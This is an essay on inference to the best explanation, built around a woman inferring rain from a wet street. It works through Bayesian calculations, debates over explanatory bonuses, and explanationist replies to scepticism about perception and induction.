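If a consequence fails the test, the woman need not give it up, but she should ask what else supports it. Wright lists what a person takes for granted when he glances at his watch for the time: that it hasn't stopped, that someone set it correctly, that his eyes are working, that he hasn't unknowingly changed time zones, and that the Earth still turns once in 24 hours. The glance confirms none of these. He has evidence for some and may assume others without it. Which ones he ought to check depends partly on what is at stake.

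The woman can deduce from "the street is wet" that it is not dry and dusty, and the way the street looks justifies that conclusion. She can also deduce that it is not a dry street coated with varnish, but for that she relies on what she knows about streets. That knowledge is usually enough, but if a film crew had been working outside her house the night before, she would have to touch the road to check.

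## Inferring the best explanation of what was seen

The woman cannot deduce from the wet street that it rained overnight, so she has to infer rain as the explanation for what she sees. Gilbert Harman named this kind of reasoning "inference to the best explanation" in 1965.

People routinely infer the best explanation of what they see. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), you come into the kitchen one morning and find a plate with crumbs, a jar of jam and an empty milk carton. You conclude that a housemate had a midnight snack and was too tired to clear up. A burglar might have stopped to eat, or a housemate might have arranged the scene to fool you, but these explanations seem contrived. You reach your conclusion without statistics on how often any of these things happen.

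### Listing and comparing explanations

Under Harman's original description, which *Inferring and Explaining* quotes, a person must be able to reject every other hypothesis that might explain the evidence before she may infer the one she prefers. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* raises the possibility that nobody can do this in typical cases. The woman certainly can't rule out every other way for a street to get wet.

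Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, requires less. People compare the competing explanations available to them and infer the best one, provided it is "sufficiently good". *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of such reasoning in language models, divides his method into two stages: producing a short list of plausible explanations and then selecting from it. If none is good enough, the person should suspend judgement.

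Harman notes in *Competition for Evidential Support* that competing hypotheses need not contradict each other, and he regards the question of when they compete as unsolved. Rain and a cleaning lorry, for example, are rival explanations of the wet street, though both may have come in the same night. "It rained" and "a cold front passed over" are not rivals, because the front may have brought the rain.

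### Likely explanations and illuminating ones

The "best" explanation can mean the one most likely to be true, or the one that would give the most understanding if true. Lipton calls these the likeliest and the loveliest explanations. For example, the claim that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is almost certainly true but explains very little.

Lipton thinks "best" should mean loveliest, because advising people to infer the likeliest explanation doesn't tell them how to identify it. He proposes that people use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. An explanation is lovelier if it covers more kinds of fact, covers them more precisely, describes a mechanism, connects things that seemed unrelated, or simplifies the overall picture. Harman's list, also quoted in *Inferring and Explaining*, includes being simpler, more plausible and less ad hoc.

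Bas van Fraassen objects that a more informative hypothesis can't be more probable than a less informative one. This is clearly true when one hypothesis adds detail to another. "An hour of heavy rain fell at three o'clock" would explain more than "it rained", but it can't be more probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the point doesn't apply when neither hypothesis extends the other. The rain hypothesis doesn't extend the lorry hypothesis, so rain may be both the lovelier explanation and the likelier one. But the objection is a good reason not to add a detail, such as when the rain fell, just because it would make the explanation more satisfying, since a wet street is hardly any evidence for it.

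It is harder to show that loveliness is a reliable guide. Lipton argues that scientists do use it, because this would explain why the theories they judge most likely are also the ones that would give the most understanding. Even if he is right, this shows only how scientists reason. Lipton admits that it is unclear why the loveliest hypothesis should also be the most likely to be true, though he adds that the success of any other method of induction would be just as mysterious. The encyclopedia also cites some evidence of bias from experiments by Tania Lombrozo, in which people sometimes greatly overestimated the probability of simple explanations.

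### Why here and not next door

The best explanation depends on what needs explaining. In Lipton's example, a rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose instead of falling, but not why it rose instead of breaking the glass. He calls such explanations contrastive. They give a cause that made the difference between what happened and a particular alternative. If Smith had untreated syphilis and Jones did not, this may explain why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a form of partial paralysis. It does not explain why Smith rather than Doe developed paresis if Doe also had untreated syphilis.

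Rain would explain why the woman's street is wet rather than dry. But if the next street is dry, rain would not explain the difference between them, because rain normally falls on both. A lorry that cleaned only her street would explain the difference.

Contrasts of this kind helped Ignaz Semmelweis find the cause of childbed fever in the nineteenth century. Nearly all the women who caught it at his hospital were in one of the two maternity wards. This counted against any cause that affected both wards equally, such as an epidemic in the district. Medical students went straight from autopsies to examining women in the affected ward, but did not examine women in the other. Semmelweis inferred that the students were carrying the infection. When he had them disinfect their hands, he obtained a second contrast, between the affected ward before and after the change.

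A single glance lets an observer compare different places but not different times. If the woman wants to know why the street is wet, she should look for a dry place nearby.

### Working through the wet street

Suppose that it rains on 30% of nights. On another 5% it doesn't rain but a cleaning lorry sprays the street, and on the remaining 65% neither happens. The street looks wet in the morning after 95% of rainy nights, 90% of nights with only the lorry, and 1% of the others.

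To apply Bayes' rule to three hypotheses, the woman multiplies each one's earlier probability by the chance of a wet-looking street if that hypothesis is true. The products are 0.285, 0.045 and 0.0065, which add up to 0.3365. She then divides each product by this total to get the new probabilities.

| Explanation | Before the glance | Chance that the street looks wet | After seeing the street | Chance that the roofs look wet | After seeing both |
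|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 30% | 0.95 | 84.7% | 0.95 | 99.6% |
| Lorry, no rain | 5% | 0.90 | 13.4% | 0.02 | 0.3% |
| Neither | 65% | 0.01 | 1.9% | 0.01 | 0.02% |

The look of the street nearly rules out "neither", but it hardly distinguishes rain from the lorry. Rain was six times as probable as the lorry before she looked and 6.3 times as probable afterwards. She therefore prefers rain almost entirely because she knows that rain is more common.

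The roofs are much better evidence on this point. They look wet after 95% of rainy nights but only 2% of nights with just the lorry, so seeing them wet multiplies the odds of rain against the lorry by 47.5. If the roofs had looked dry, the probability of rain would have fallen to 22%.

Suppose she can't see the roofs but notices that the road is dry beyond her neighbour's gate. If a dry stretch there has a 2% chance after rain, a 60% chance after the lorry and a 90% chance otherwise, then the probability of rain falls from 85% to 15% and that of the lorry rises to 70%.

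### Several details or several looks

The calculation for the roofs assumes that how the street looks and how the roofs look are independent given any one of the three hypotheses. Once we suppose that it rained, for example, seeing the street doesn't further help us predict how the roofs will look. Wet streets and wet roofs usually occur together, but the calculation assumes that this is only because rain causes both.

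The assumption can fail if one fault affects the whole glance. Suppose that whenever the street looks wet without rain or a lorry, it is because condensation on the window makes everything outside look wet. The roofs will then look wet too, so the chance of their looking wet under "neither" is 1 instead of 0.01. After seeing a wet-looking street and wet-looking roofs, the woman can be 97.3% confident of rain instead of 99.6%. The change is small because "neither" was already improbable.

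Looking at the street again would help far less than looking at the roofs, because a wet street will still look wet, whatever wetted it. At best, further looks could confirm that the street really was wet. Even if this eliminated "neither", the probability of rain would rise only to 86%, which is 0.285 divided by 0.285 plus 0.045. Even if each look counted as fresh evidence with the same chances as before, she would need 72 more looks at the street to favour rain over the lorry as strongly as one look at the roofs does.

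More detail does not always help, though. A detail is useful when it is much more probable under one explanation than under another, so a wet pavement would add little if the lorry usually sprays the pavement too.

### What background knowledge supplies

Someone without the woman's knowledge of the neighbourhood could see exactly what she sees and rightly reach a different conclusion. Her knowledge includes which rival explanations to consider. A visitor who had never heard of cleaning lorries would treat the mornings after a lorry had passed as ordinary dry ones, and so would be more confident of rain than she is, at 98%, after seeing the street.

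Background knowledge also determines how probable each explanation was beforehand and how well it predicts what she sees. In a town where it rains on only 2% of nights, the same wet street would make the lorry 61% probable and rain only 26%. If it rains as often as in the original example, but the morning is so hot that only 20% of rainy nights leave the street wet, rain is 54% probable. Background knowledge she gains after the glance can also undercut her explanation, for example if she learns that the lorry had come.

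### The best of a bad lot

Van Fraassen's best-known objection is that people can compare only the explanations they have thought of, and the best of these may be "the best of a bad lot". To trust it, they would need a reason to think that the true explanation is usually among those they compare. He finds it implausible that people have a special gift for thinking of true explanations.

Suppose there is a drought, and the probability that it rained last night was 0.002. The probability that a lorry came was 0.001, because the council has nearly stopped spraying. If the woman compares only these two, she finds rain about twice as probable as the lorry. But the pipes under her street are old, and the probability that a water main burst was 0.01. If a burst main has a 95% chance of leaving the street wet, and these are the only three possibilities, it is 77% probable that a main burst and only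 15% probable that it rained. She would therefore be wrong to conclude that it rained, even though rain was more likely than the lorry.

One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with Theo Kuipers, is to conclude only that the best explanation on the list is closer to the truth than the others. This avoids the objection but often wouldn't help the woman much, since she wants to know whether it rained. Lipton and Alan Musgrave keep the stronger conclusion but require the best explanation to also be good enough. The encyclopedia points out that nobody has supplied a criterion for being good enough.

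Lipton also suggested adding the hypothesis "none of the above", so that the list is certain to include the truth. But this hypothesis may predict nothing definite. When physicists are choosing between special relativity and an older theory of the ether, for example, nobody can say what to expect if both are false.

This difficulty is much less serious for streets. "Neither" in the table is a hypothesis of this kind, and the woman can estimate from experience how often her street looks wet without rain or a lorry. On an ordinary morning, the 1% figure already includes burst mains, even if she has never thought of them. The objection is stronger when conditions are unusual and her past experience no longer applies. In the drought, the chance that rain or the lorry would wet the street was less than 0.3%. When all the listed explanations made what she sees this improbable, she has good reason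 to look for another, though improbable things do sometimes happen.

### Extra credit for a good explanation

So far, explanations have earned probability only through Bayes' rule. Some people may think that rain deserves something extra because it *explains* the wet street. In a rule that van Fraassen discussed in order to criticise it, the best explanation receives a bonus:

new probability = (prior × likelihood + bonus) ÷ total of the same quantity for all the hypotheses

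Only the best explanation gets a bonus. A bonus of 0.05 raises rain's share from 84.7% to 86.7% (0.335 out of 0.3865).

Van Fraassen argued that anyone who follows such a rule will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose a bookmaker knows that the woman will add the bonus. Before she looks, he pays her £84.70 for a ticket that obliges her to pay him £100 if it rained. If the street doesn't look wet, she returns his money and the bet is off. If it does look wet, he sells her an identical ticket for £86.68. She thinks each price is fair at the time, but the tickets cancel out and she has lost £1.98. To make sure she also loses if the street looks dry, the bookmaker gets her to bet 50p beforehand that it will look wet, at odds she considers fair. She wins 99p on this bet if the street looks wet, which reduces her overall loss to 99p. If it looks dry, she loses the 50p.

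Douven (2020), in *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning*, replies that a foreseeable loss may be worth accepting. Restaurant meals reliably cost more than cooking at home, but people get something for their money. He also notes that a person who looks ahead before betting may avoid the trap while keeping the bonus. For him, the important question is whether the bonus brings any benefit.

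People do seem to give something like a bonus to hypotheses that explain well. In an experiment by Douven and Jonah Schupbach, participants saw ten balls drawn one at a time from one of two urns, without knowing which. One urn held 30 black balls and 10 white, and the other held 15 black and 25 white. After each draw, participants rated how well each urn would explain the draws so far and how probable it was that the balls came from the first urn. The correct probabilities combined with the explanation ratings predicted participants' probability estimates better than the correct probabilities alone did.

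### Simulations of explanatory reasoning

To look for benefits, Douven simulated agents trying to learn how often a coin lands heads. The true chance was one of 11 values from 0 to 1, which the agents initially treated as equally probable. After each toss, the bonus rule gave 0.05 to the value closest to the proportion of heads so far. Douven ran 1,000 sequences of 500 tosses for each value. Agents using the bonus rule typically became 90% confident of the truth after about 100 tosses, while agents using Bayes' rule usually took considerably longer.

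After ten tosses of a fair coin, there is also about a 75% chance that the bonus goes to a false hypothesis. Douven measured accuracy with the Brier score, which penalises an agent for the squared distance between its probabilities and the truth. On average, the bonus rule was less accurate than Bayes' rule for most values, though the differences were not statistically significant.

He then simulated a case where both speed and accuracy matter. Each doctor in an intensive care unit treated 100 patients, whose risk of death rose with time. The doctor received one test result per unit of time and intervened once 90% confident of a diagnosis. A correct intervention lowered the risk of death, and a wrong one raised it. Of the 200 doctors, 50 used Bayes' rule and 50 used the bonus rule, with bonuses of various sizes. The other 100 used two rules that rewarded hypotheses according to formal measures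 of explanatory power. The more successful half of the doctors and a copy of each formed the next generation, and each simulation lasted 100 generations.

Across 100 simulations, the doctors who used Bayes' rule consistently died out. The bonus rule was the most common at the end, with a typical bonus of only about 0.01. Douven calculates that it would save 14 more patients in every 10,000 than one of the other explanatory rules and 24 more than the other. But users of the bonus rule declined sharply in the early generations, when their bonuses averaged about 0.125, apparently because such a large bonus was a serious handicap.

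These results do not show that the woman should add a bonus for rain. None of the doctors could act until they were 90% confident, a requirement Douven based on research into how physicians decide. Without that requirement, a doctor using Bayes' rule could act at a lower probability whenever waiting was too dangerous. If the doctor's starting probabilities matched the real frequencies, no other rule could do better on average than Bayes' rule combined with the best policy for when to act. The bonus may have helped mainly by making overcautious doctors act sooner.

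Trpin and Pellert's *Inference to the Best Explanation in Uncertain Evidential Situations* extended the coin simulations to agents who are unsure how the coin landed. Their situation is closer to a glance in poor light. Douven reports that his earlier results carried over.

More recently, *Assessing inference to the best explanation posteriors* (De Pretis, Glielmo and Landes, 2025) compared Bayes' rule with several explanatory rules in a simulated stock market. Each rule was used to infer, from the average and variability of prices, which of 289 trading strategies some of the traders were following. The 20 scenarios combined two market settings, five true strategies and two measures of error. One explanatory rule performed best in 15 scenarios and Bayes' rule in three, but the rule that was best in 15 came last in some of the others.

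The successful rule scored each hypothesis by multiplying the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis by the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Because all the strategies began with equal probabilities, this is equivalent to squaring the likelihoods. Someone who had seen the same evidence twice, independently, would get the same answer from Bayes' rule. The test also used the evidence that was most probable on the true strategy, which probably favoured a rule that gives evidence extra weight. Real evidence is sometimes misleading, and the rule would give misleading evidence extra weight too. De Pretis and colleagues themselves conclude that sweeping claims for either approach are not justified.

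### Is being a good explanation evidence?

Roche and Sober, in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant*, reject the bonus without appealing to bets. Let H be a hypothesis, O an observation, and E the claim that H would explain O if both were true. They argue that:

P(H, given O and E) = P(H, given O)

Once a person has taken an observation into account, learning that a hypothesis would explain it should not change her confidence in that hypothesis. One example is smoking and lung cancer. Suppose we know from records what proportion of people who developed lung cancer after the age of 50 had smoked at least 10,000 cigarettes before that age. This gives the probability that a particular patient was a heavy smoker. The statistician R. A. Fisher once suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and cancer, in which case smoking would not explain the cancer. But the proportion of heavy smokers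 among the patients is the same whether or not Fisher was right.

Similarly, if rain preceded 85 of the last 100 mornings on which the street looked wet, the woman can be about 85% confident of rain this morning. Reminding her that rain makes streets wet should not raise her confidence to 90%. Explanation still matters for other purposes. If smoking causes cancer, persuading people to stop will reduce the number of cases, whereas on Fisher's hypothesis it will not.

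In a 2004 book, Lipton had already proposed a way for explanation to matter within Bayes' rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed that people should use explanatory considerations to choose the prior probabilities and likelihoods the rule needs. Roche and Sober object that priors are often conclusions drawn from earlier observations, and their argument already applies to those conclusions. They also doubt that explanation can help with priors that rest on no observations, because how much a hypothesis explains depends on what else is true, and nobody knows this at that stage.

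Their argument is convincing when the frequencies are known, but the woman may not know them. The visitor who had never heard of cleaning lorries gave the lorry a probability of 0.2% after seeing the wet street. If someone tells him that these lorries spray water, he learns that a lorry would explain the wet street, and its probability should rise to 13%. Roche and Sober could say that he has corrected his estimate of how often lorries leave streets wet, and that the explanation adds nothing more. That seems right, but he knew to correct the estimate because he learned about the explanation. Dellsén, in *The Heuristic Conception of Inference to the Best Explanation*, gives the method a similarly practical role. He thinks it mainly helps people find the most probable explanation available, which they can use as a working hypothesis while they investigate further.

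McCain and Poston, in *The Evidential Impact of Explanatory Considerations*, argue that explanation can make a probability more resilient, meaning less likely to change given new evidence, even if it does not raise it. Suppose that two neighbours are both 85% confident that a wet street means rain. One knows only that it had rained on 17 of the last 20 mornings when the street was wet. The other also knows what wets the street and when the cleaning lorries run. The council then orders extra cleaning for a festival, and the street is wet on three mornings without rain. The first neighbour's estimate falls to 17 out of 23, or 74%. The second can attribute those three mornings to the festival and keep her estimate for ordinary weeks.

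Roche and Sober say in *Explanatoriness and evidence* that McCain and Poston accept the equation in cases like the one about smoking. The two pairs disagree there largely over whether resilience should count as a kind of evidential support. Nevin Climenhaga goes further, arguing that the equation gives the wrong answer in a slightly different case about smoking. Roche and Sober reply to him in *Is explanatoriness a guide to confirmation?* Lange (2023) argues in *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation* that Roche and Sober have not shown that there is nothing special about explanation.

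Resilience may also help determine when an explanation is good enough to believe. According to the Lockean thesis, a common view, a person should believe whatever is probable enough. *Explanatory Inference Un-Locke-d* proposes replacing it with the Humean thesis, which also requires the probability to be stable, and argues that explanatory inference can then go beyond Bayes' rule while remaining compatible with it. After seeing only the street, the woman at the window is 85% confident that it rained, which may be high enough for the Lockean thesis. But her confidence would fall to 22% if she looked up and saw dry roofs, so if belief requires stability, she should probably check the roofs before making up her mind.

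## Asking whether trust in the senses is itself such an inference

The woman believes that it rained because rain would explain the wet street. According to explanationism about perception, her belief that there is a street at all has the same kind of support, because real streets best explain why she seems to see streets.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce came close to this view in his 1903 lecture *The Three Cotary Propositions*, where he said that abductive, or explanatory, inference "shades into perceptual judgment". He regarded a perceptual judgement as an extreme case of such inference, which a person cannot control or criticise because they are not fully conscious of making it.

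Peirce's examples in *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments* come from everyday life. An outline drawing of some steps seems to show them from above and then suddenly from below, though the lines have not moved. Readers miss misprints because their eyes correct them. Peirce never heard the clock in his study strike unless it struck the wrong hour. But he saw one difference between perceiving and guessing at an explanation. Anyone can doubt a guess, but Peirce could not conceive of someone having the same percept, attending to it carefully, and judging it clearly not red when he himself found it prominently red.

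These examples are good evidence that people interpret what they sense. They leave open whether a person needs a reason to trust the interpretation.

### Unconscious inference

Hatfield (2001), in *Perception as Unconscious Inference*, credits the physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz with the classic modern statement of the theory that vision depends on unconscious inferences. Ptolemy had already applied the idea to how people see size, as had Ibn al-Haytham around 1030. A 4-metre car seen from 40 metres away takes up about as much of the visual field as a 40-centimetre toy car seen from 4 metres, so the visual system has to combine visual angle with distance to get the size right. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, vision has to make its inferences within about a tenth to a third of a second, before the person is aware of seeing anything.

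Theorists disagree about whether perception is literally inference. Helmholtz thought perception uses the same mental mechanisms as ordinary reasoning. Others say it only resembles reasoning, or that the visual system has its own inferential mechanisms. Hatfield points out that anyone who takes "inference" literally has to say what the premises are and how the visual system gets from them to a conclusion.

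That dispute is about how experiences arise, whereas explanationism is about what justifies beliefs. The woman doesn't know what angle a parked car takes up in her visual field, so she could hardly offer it as her reason for thinking the car is full-sized. A dogmatist can therefore accept everything Helmholtz says about vision and still hold that her belief is immediately justified.

### The argument for an external world

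Bertrand Russell gave a short version of the explanationist argument in 1912, in *The Existence of Matter*. Laurence BonJour, Kevin McCain and Vogel (1990), in *Cartesian Skepticism and Inference to the Best Explanation*, have since defended more detailed ones. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. A person can know what her experiences are like without assuming that anything exists outside her mind.
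2. Her experiences are orderly in certain ways.
3. The hypothesis that lasting objects cause them explains this order better than any rival does.
4. If one hypothesis explains her evidence well, and much better than its rivals, she has justification for believing it.
5. She therefore has justification for believing that there are lasting objects outside her mind.

She needs one more step to conclude that the street is wet. Given that there is a world of lasting objects, a wet street best explains what she sees this morning.

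Russell allows very little into the first premise. When he looks at his table, he says, he can be certain only that "a brown colour is being seen", not that a lasting self is seeing it. He also refuses to rely on other people's reports of seeing the table. He knows of other people only by seeing and hearing them, so to use their testimony he would have to assume what he is trying to show.

A person must be able to work out the third premise without trusting her senses, or the argument would be circular. Dogmatists answer the sceptic by denying that the woman needs a reason to trust appearances. Explanationists say she has a reason that does not depend on perception.

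The fourth premise requires more than being better than each rival separately, since even the best explanation may be improbable. Hasan (2018) acknowledges this in *Skepticism and Spatial Objects*. He is inclined to think that the ordinary-world hypothesis meets the stricter standard, but argues only that it is much better than the traditional sceptical hypotheses.

### Russell's cat

Russell's main example is a cat that he sees in one part of a room and later in another. If the cat exists when nobody is looking, it walked from one place to the other. If it is only a set of experiences, it stopped existing when he looked away and reappeared somewhere else. The cat is also hungrier than before, and it would be odd for its appetite to grow while it did not exist. Russell concludes that it is simpler to suppose the cat is real.

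The example requires two sightings with a gap between them. Suppose there are 100 places in the room where a cat could appear, and a cat can reach ten of them between one glance and the next. If a real cat is walking about, the next sighting will be in one of those ten. If cat-like patches of colour turn up at random, the chance of this is one in ten. Each further sighting within reach therefore multiplies the odds in favour of a real cat by 10, and after seven sightings they are a million times what they were after the first. The first sighting favours neither hypothesis, since on both of them the patch might have appeared anywhere.

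Hasan makes a similar point about shape. Three lines that seem to meet at a point may be the corner of a box or three separate wires that happen to line up from where the viewer stands. If she moves slightly to one side, the lines of a real corner will still meet, at different angles, but the wires will no longer seem to meet. He argues that geometry lets people work out which views a solid object would produce, and that their experiences over time fit those predictions in great detail. From a train, for example, nearby bushes rush past while a distant barn hardly seems to move.

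In *The Facts of Perception* (1878), Helmholtz describes how someone might first arrive at the idea of lasting objects. He imagines a man with no experience, surrounded by things that do not move. The man's sensations stay the same while he keeps still and change when he moves, and the earlier ones return when he moves back. After enough of this he concludes, by what Helmholtz calls a kind of inductive inference, that he could have had any of these sensations at any time by making the right movement. The objects then seem to him to exist all along. Even the simplest version of this lesson takes three experiences, one before he moves, one after he moves, and one after he returns.

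### What a single experience leaves

A single experience gives the explanationist much less to work with, though sometimes it has some order to explain. The woman's view of the street does, since the parked cars look smaller towards the far end and the kerbs converge. A three-dimensional street would explain both at once. An experience of plain red from edge to edge has no such order. But a flat picture of a street would look the same for a moment, and only a second view from another position would show the difference.

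Simplicity may even favour the sceptic when there is only one experience to explain. A deceiving demon would need just one picture to produce it, whereas faking years of orderly experience would mean keeping track of every cat, street and shower of rain. A whole world of lasting objects is a lot to assume in order to explain a single view.

The woman also has many years of earlier experience, but her argument would be circular if she relied on her knowledge that streets exist and that rain wets them, because that assumes the external world she is arguing for. She can avoid this by relying only on what her earlier experiences were like: how the look of the street changed as she walked along it, and how it came back when she returned. That record supports the general hypothesis that there are lasting objects, and she can then use the hypothesis to interpret this morning's glance.

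She still has to trust her memory. A mind created a moment ago with false memories would seem to remember just as much, and explaining her apparent memories by a real past would be another inference to the best explanation. But trusting memory is different from trusting the senses, so the argument is not circular in the way the sceptic alleged. If the argument works, she can learn a great deal about the street from the glance, even though it adds almost nothing to her reasons for believing in an external world.

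### Hypotheses built to match

A sceptic can offer a stronger rival than random patches of colour by taking the ordinary account of the world and replacing each object with something else that has the same effects. In Vogel's example, a brain is connected to a computer that holds one file for each ordinary object. Where wind would move a sheet of paper, a "wind" file activates a "paper" file, and the person has the same experiences in either case. This hypothesis predicts every sighting of the cat as well as the ordinary one does, so the likelihood ratio is 1 however long she watches. If the ordinary hypothesis is more probable, it must have been more probable before she started watching.

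Vogel replies that the computer hypothesis needs extra laws. Two solid objects cannot be in the same place, and he takes this to follow from what it is to be in a place. Two files can share any property that stands in for location, so the sceptic has to add a law that they never do. Similarly, a route between two points through a third cannot be shorter than the direct route, but nothing about magnetic patterns on a disc ensures that the numbers standing in for distances obey this rule. Other things being equal, an explanation with fewer unexplained laws is better.

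Hasan raises two difficulties for this reply. First, if objects consist of particles, the forces between those particles may be all that stops two objects from occupying the same place, so the ordinary hypothesis may need a law here too. Second, a demon who imagines a space cannot imagine one that breaks the laws of geometry, so the necessary truths hold in its imagination too. McCain answers that the demon must also choose a plan and stick to it. But Hasan points out that the ordinary world also has to stay stable, so it is unclear what the demon hypothesis adds.

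BonJour objects that such hypotheses depend on a representation of the ordinary world. They succeed only if both the ordinary world would have produced our experiences and the demon or computer can imitate it, so there seems to be more that could go wrong. He admits that this argument does not work against an all-powerful God, who could not fail at the imitation.

Hasan's defence is that a single relation, projection in space, accounts for every view of an object, whereas the computer would need a separate rule connecting each position to each view. This overstates the difference, because a video game can draw a room from every angle with one set of formulas. But such a game contains a model of the room, so the sceptic's hypothesis now includes both a represented world and a machine that turns it into experiences. Hasan has a stronger reply to hypotheses of this kind. A demon who represents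 a whole universe must also intend to give the woman the experiences she would have at one spot in it. Without that intention, nothing explains why she sees the near side of a parked car and not its engine or its atoms. On the ordinary hypothesis, the explanation is that she sees only what affects her eyes.

Matthew Gifford objects in *Skepticism and elegance* (2013) that Vogel overlooks the gap between having a property and appearing to have it. Geometry may explain why a square table projects a certain shape towards the eye, but it doesn't explain why anyone has an experience of that shape. The ordinary hypothesis therefore needs further laws to connect objects with experiences. The sceptic needs such laws too, so the objection perhaps reduces the ordinary hypothesis's advantage without reversing it.

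David Chalmers answers differently in *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism*, arguing that most of our beliefs about the external world are about its structure. A computer that matched this structure would make those beliefs true. The woman would still be right that the street was wet, though streets and water would be made of computation. If Chalmers is right, she need not rule out the matched hypothesis, but she also learns less from her experience than she may have supposed about what the street is ultimately made of.

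### Circular reasoning and ordinary perceivers

In 1993 William Alston published an influential critique of explanatory arguments for the reliability of the senses. He objected that arguments for this conclusion, explanatory or not, end up relying on the senses. Explanationists might rely on them when describing the order in experience, if they can describe it only by mentioning physical objects such as cats and rooms. They might also rely on them when preferring simple explanations, if they learned from the observed world that simple explanations tend to be true.

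Hasan's account meets the first worry fairly well because it describes the order in terms of shapes in the visual field and how they change. The second worry is harder to meet. Van Fraassen has argued that people may value simple and powerful theories because of their own interests, which would not make those theories more likely to be true. Roche and Sober's doubts about explanation also apply. Nobody has observed how often orderly experiences come from real worlds and how often they come from demons, so the preference for real worlds has to rest on simplicity alone.

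Beebe (2017), in *Does Skepticism Presuppose Explanationism?*, replies that sceptics also rely on explanation. The hypothesis that the animal in the pen is a disguised mule threatens the belief that it is a zebra because it would explain the animal's stripes. The hypothesis that it is a lion also conflicts with that belief, but it worries nobody. A threatening hypothesis must also do more than entail the evidence. "It isn't a zebra, but it looks exactly like one" entails the evidence, but it is hardly a threat until someone explains how it could be true. Beebe's argument makes it awkward for a sceptic to dismiss explanation altogether, but it does not show that the simpler of two explanations is more likely to be true.

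Another objection is that hardly anyone has considered the argument. Pollock and Joseph Cruz think this puts a heavy burden on explanationists, who must show that the argument is in some sense available to ordinary people. BonJour answers that the superiority of the common-sense view is quite accessible to them. They may grasp it without being able to state it. A person who has never studied geometry still expects the far side of a box to come into view as she walks round it.

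This answer is plausible as an account of propositional justification. Doxastic justification also requires people to base their beliefs on the explanation, and it is less clear that they do. Russell himself calls belief in an external world "instinctive" and says that people find it in themselves when they begin to reflect, rather than arriving at it by argument. He then argues that they may keep it because it causes no difficulties and helps simplify their account of their experiences. On that reading, explanation is a check on a belief that people already have. Reynolds goes further in *Effective Sceptical Hypotheses*, arguing that perceptual beliefs have their own justification, which involves no inference to the best explanation, and that sceptical arguments mislead us into thinking otherwise.

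### Explanationism and dogmatism compared

Vogel (1993), in *Dismissing Skeptical Possibilities*, argues that principles like Pollock's are too blunt, because people who follow them trust appearances without considering how well each hypothesis fits the evidence. He imagines Frank, who has years of coherent experience and then seems to wake up as a strange creature in a laboratory, then later seems to wake from that too, and then again. Frank probably should not put much trust in his latest experience. An explanationist can say this is because his experiences as a whole no longer have a good explanation in which the latest ones are accurate. A dogmatist has to find a defeater, and Vogel doubts that the breaks in Frank's experience count as one by themselves, since it is logically possible that everything happened just as it appeared. A dogmatist could reply that people need no further principle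 to see that repeated awakenings are a reason for doubt.

Frank has too much experience of the wrong kind. Suppose instead that someone creates a mind with no memories, gives it one experience as of a red wall, and then switches it off. A dogmatist says the mind has prima facie justification for believing that there is a red wall. Pollock's rule allows it to be as confident as the person who woke in a strange room. An explanationist says it has little or no justification, because it has seen no order over time and a red wall explains its one experience no better than many other things would. On this view, it may at most believe, in Russell's manner, that something red is being seen.

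The disagreement depends partly on how the mind was made. If it resembles Helmholtz's inexperienced man, it has sensations of colour but does not yet experience anything as a wall at a distance. Even if dogmatism is true, it then has no justification for a belief about walls. The two views clearly conflict only if the mind starts with a visual system like an adult's, so that its first experience already presents a wall.

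In that case both views have uncomfortable consequences. The explanationist has to say that the mind should not believe what it seems to see, though it has no reason for doubt. The dogmatist has to allow the mind to be almost certain that there is a wall when it has no idea whether its experiences are ever accurate. The explanationist's answer is the safer guide to how confident the mind should be, because the mind's maker could just as easily have shown it a picture. But the dogmatist may still be right that believing in the wall would not be a mistake in reasoning.

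The conflict would soon end if the maker left the mind switched on. The mind could look away from the wall and back, or move to one side and see whether the corners still met. A perceptual episode of a few seconds might include several such views, and the explanationist's case would start to get stronger with the second.

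## Generalising from a single case

The woman could also conclude from this morning's glance that it often rains here. One wet morning seems a poor reason to believe that. But a visitor from abroad who looked out of the same window and saw one car driving on the left could be almost certain that everyone in the country drives on the left.

In *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive* (1843), the philosopher John Stuart Mill asked why one instance is sometimes enough for a general conclusion, while in other cases countless instances prove very little. Whoever could answer this, he wrote, "has solved the problem of induction". When a chemist announces the properties of a new substance, people who trust the chemist accept that every sample will behave the same way. They would want the experiment repeated only to check that the chemist did it properly. By contrast, Mill thought all the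 black crows ever seen would not outweigh one reliable witness who reported catching a grey crow in an unexplored region.

Mill himself supplied part of the answer. Europeans knew only white swans for thousands of years before they came across black ones. Their evidence that nobody's head grows below the shoulders was slightly less uniform, because the Roman naturalist Pliny had reported such people. Yet most of us would more readily believe in an oddly coloured bird than in a man with his head below his shoulders, because we expect birds to vary in colour much more than people vary in anatomy. Mill thought we were right, but that nobody could explain why without a proper theory of induction.

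### Shreebles, Barratos and floridium

In *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) tested whether people take this kind of variability into account. They asked 46 students to imagine exploring a little-known island with a new bird called the shreeble, a tribe called the Barratos and a rare element called floridium. Each student read about one, three or 20 samples of each, and every sample had the property in question. The students then estimated what percentage of all shreebles, Barratos men or pieces of floridium had that property.

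After a single sample, the most common estimate was 100% for both properties of floridium and for the islanders' skin colour. Students who read about 20 blue shreebles or 20 obese islanders still generalised less than students who read about one piece of floridium. The table gives the average estimates across all three sample sizes, and the number of students who explained their answer by saying the group was uniform or that it varied.

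| Property | Average estimate | Said the group was uniform | Said the group varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floridium conducts electricity | 94% | 31 | 8 |
| Floridium burns with a green flame | 94% | 31 | 6 |
| Barratos men are brown | 94% | 31 | 8 |
| Shreebles nest in eucalyptus trees | 84% | 8 | 19 |
| Shreebles are blue | 81% | 6 | 22 |
| Barratos men are obese | 58% | 5 | 31 |

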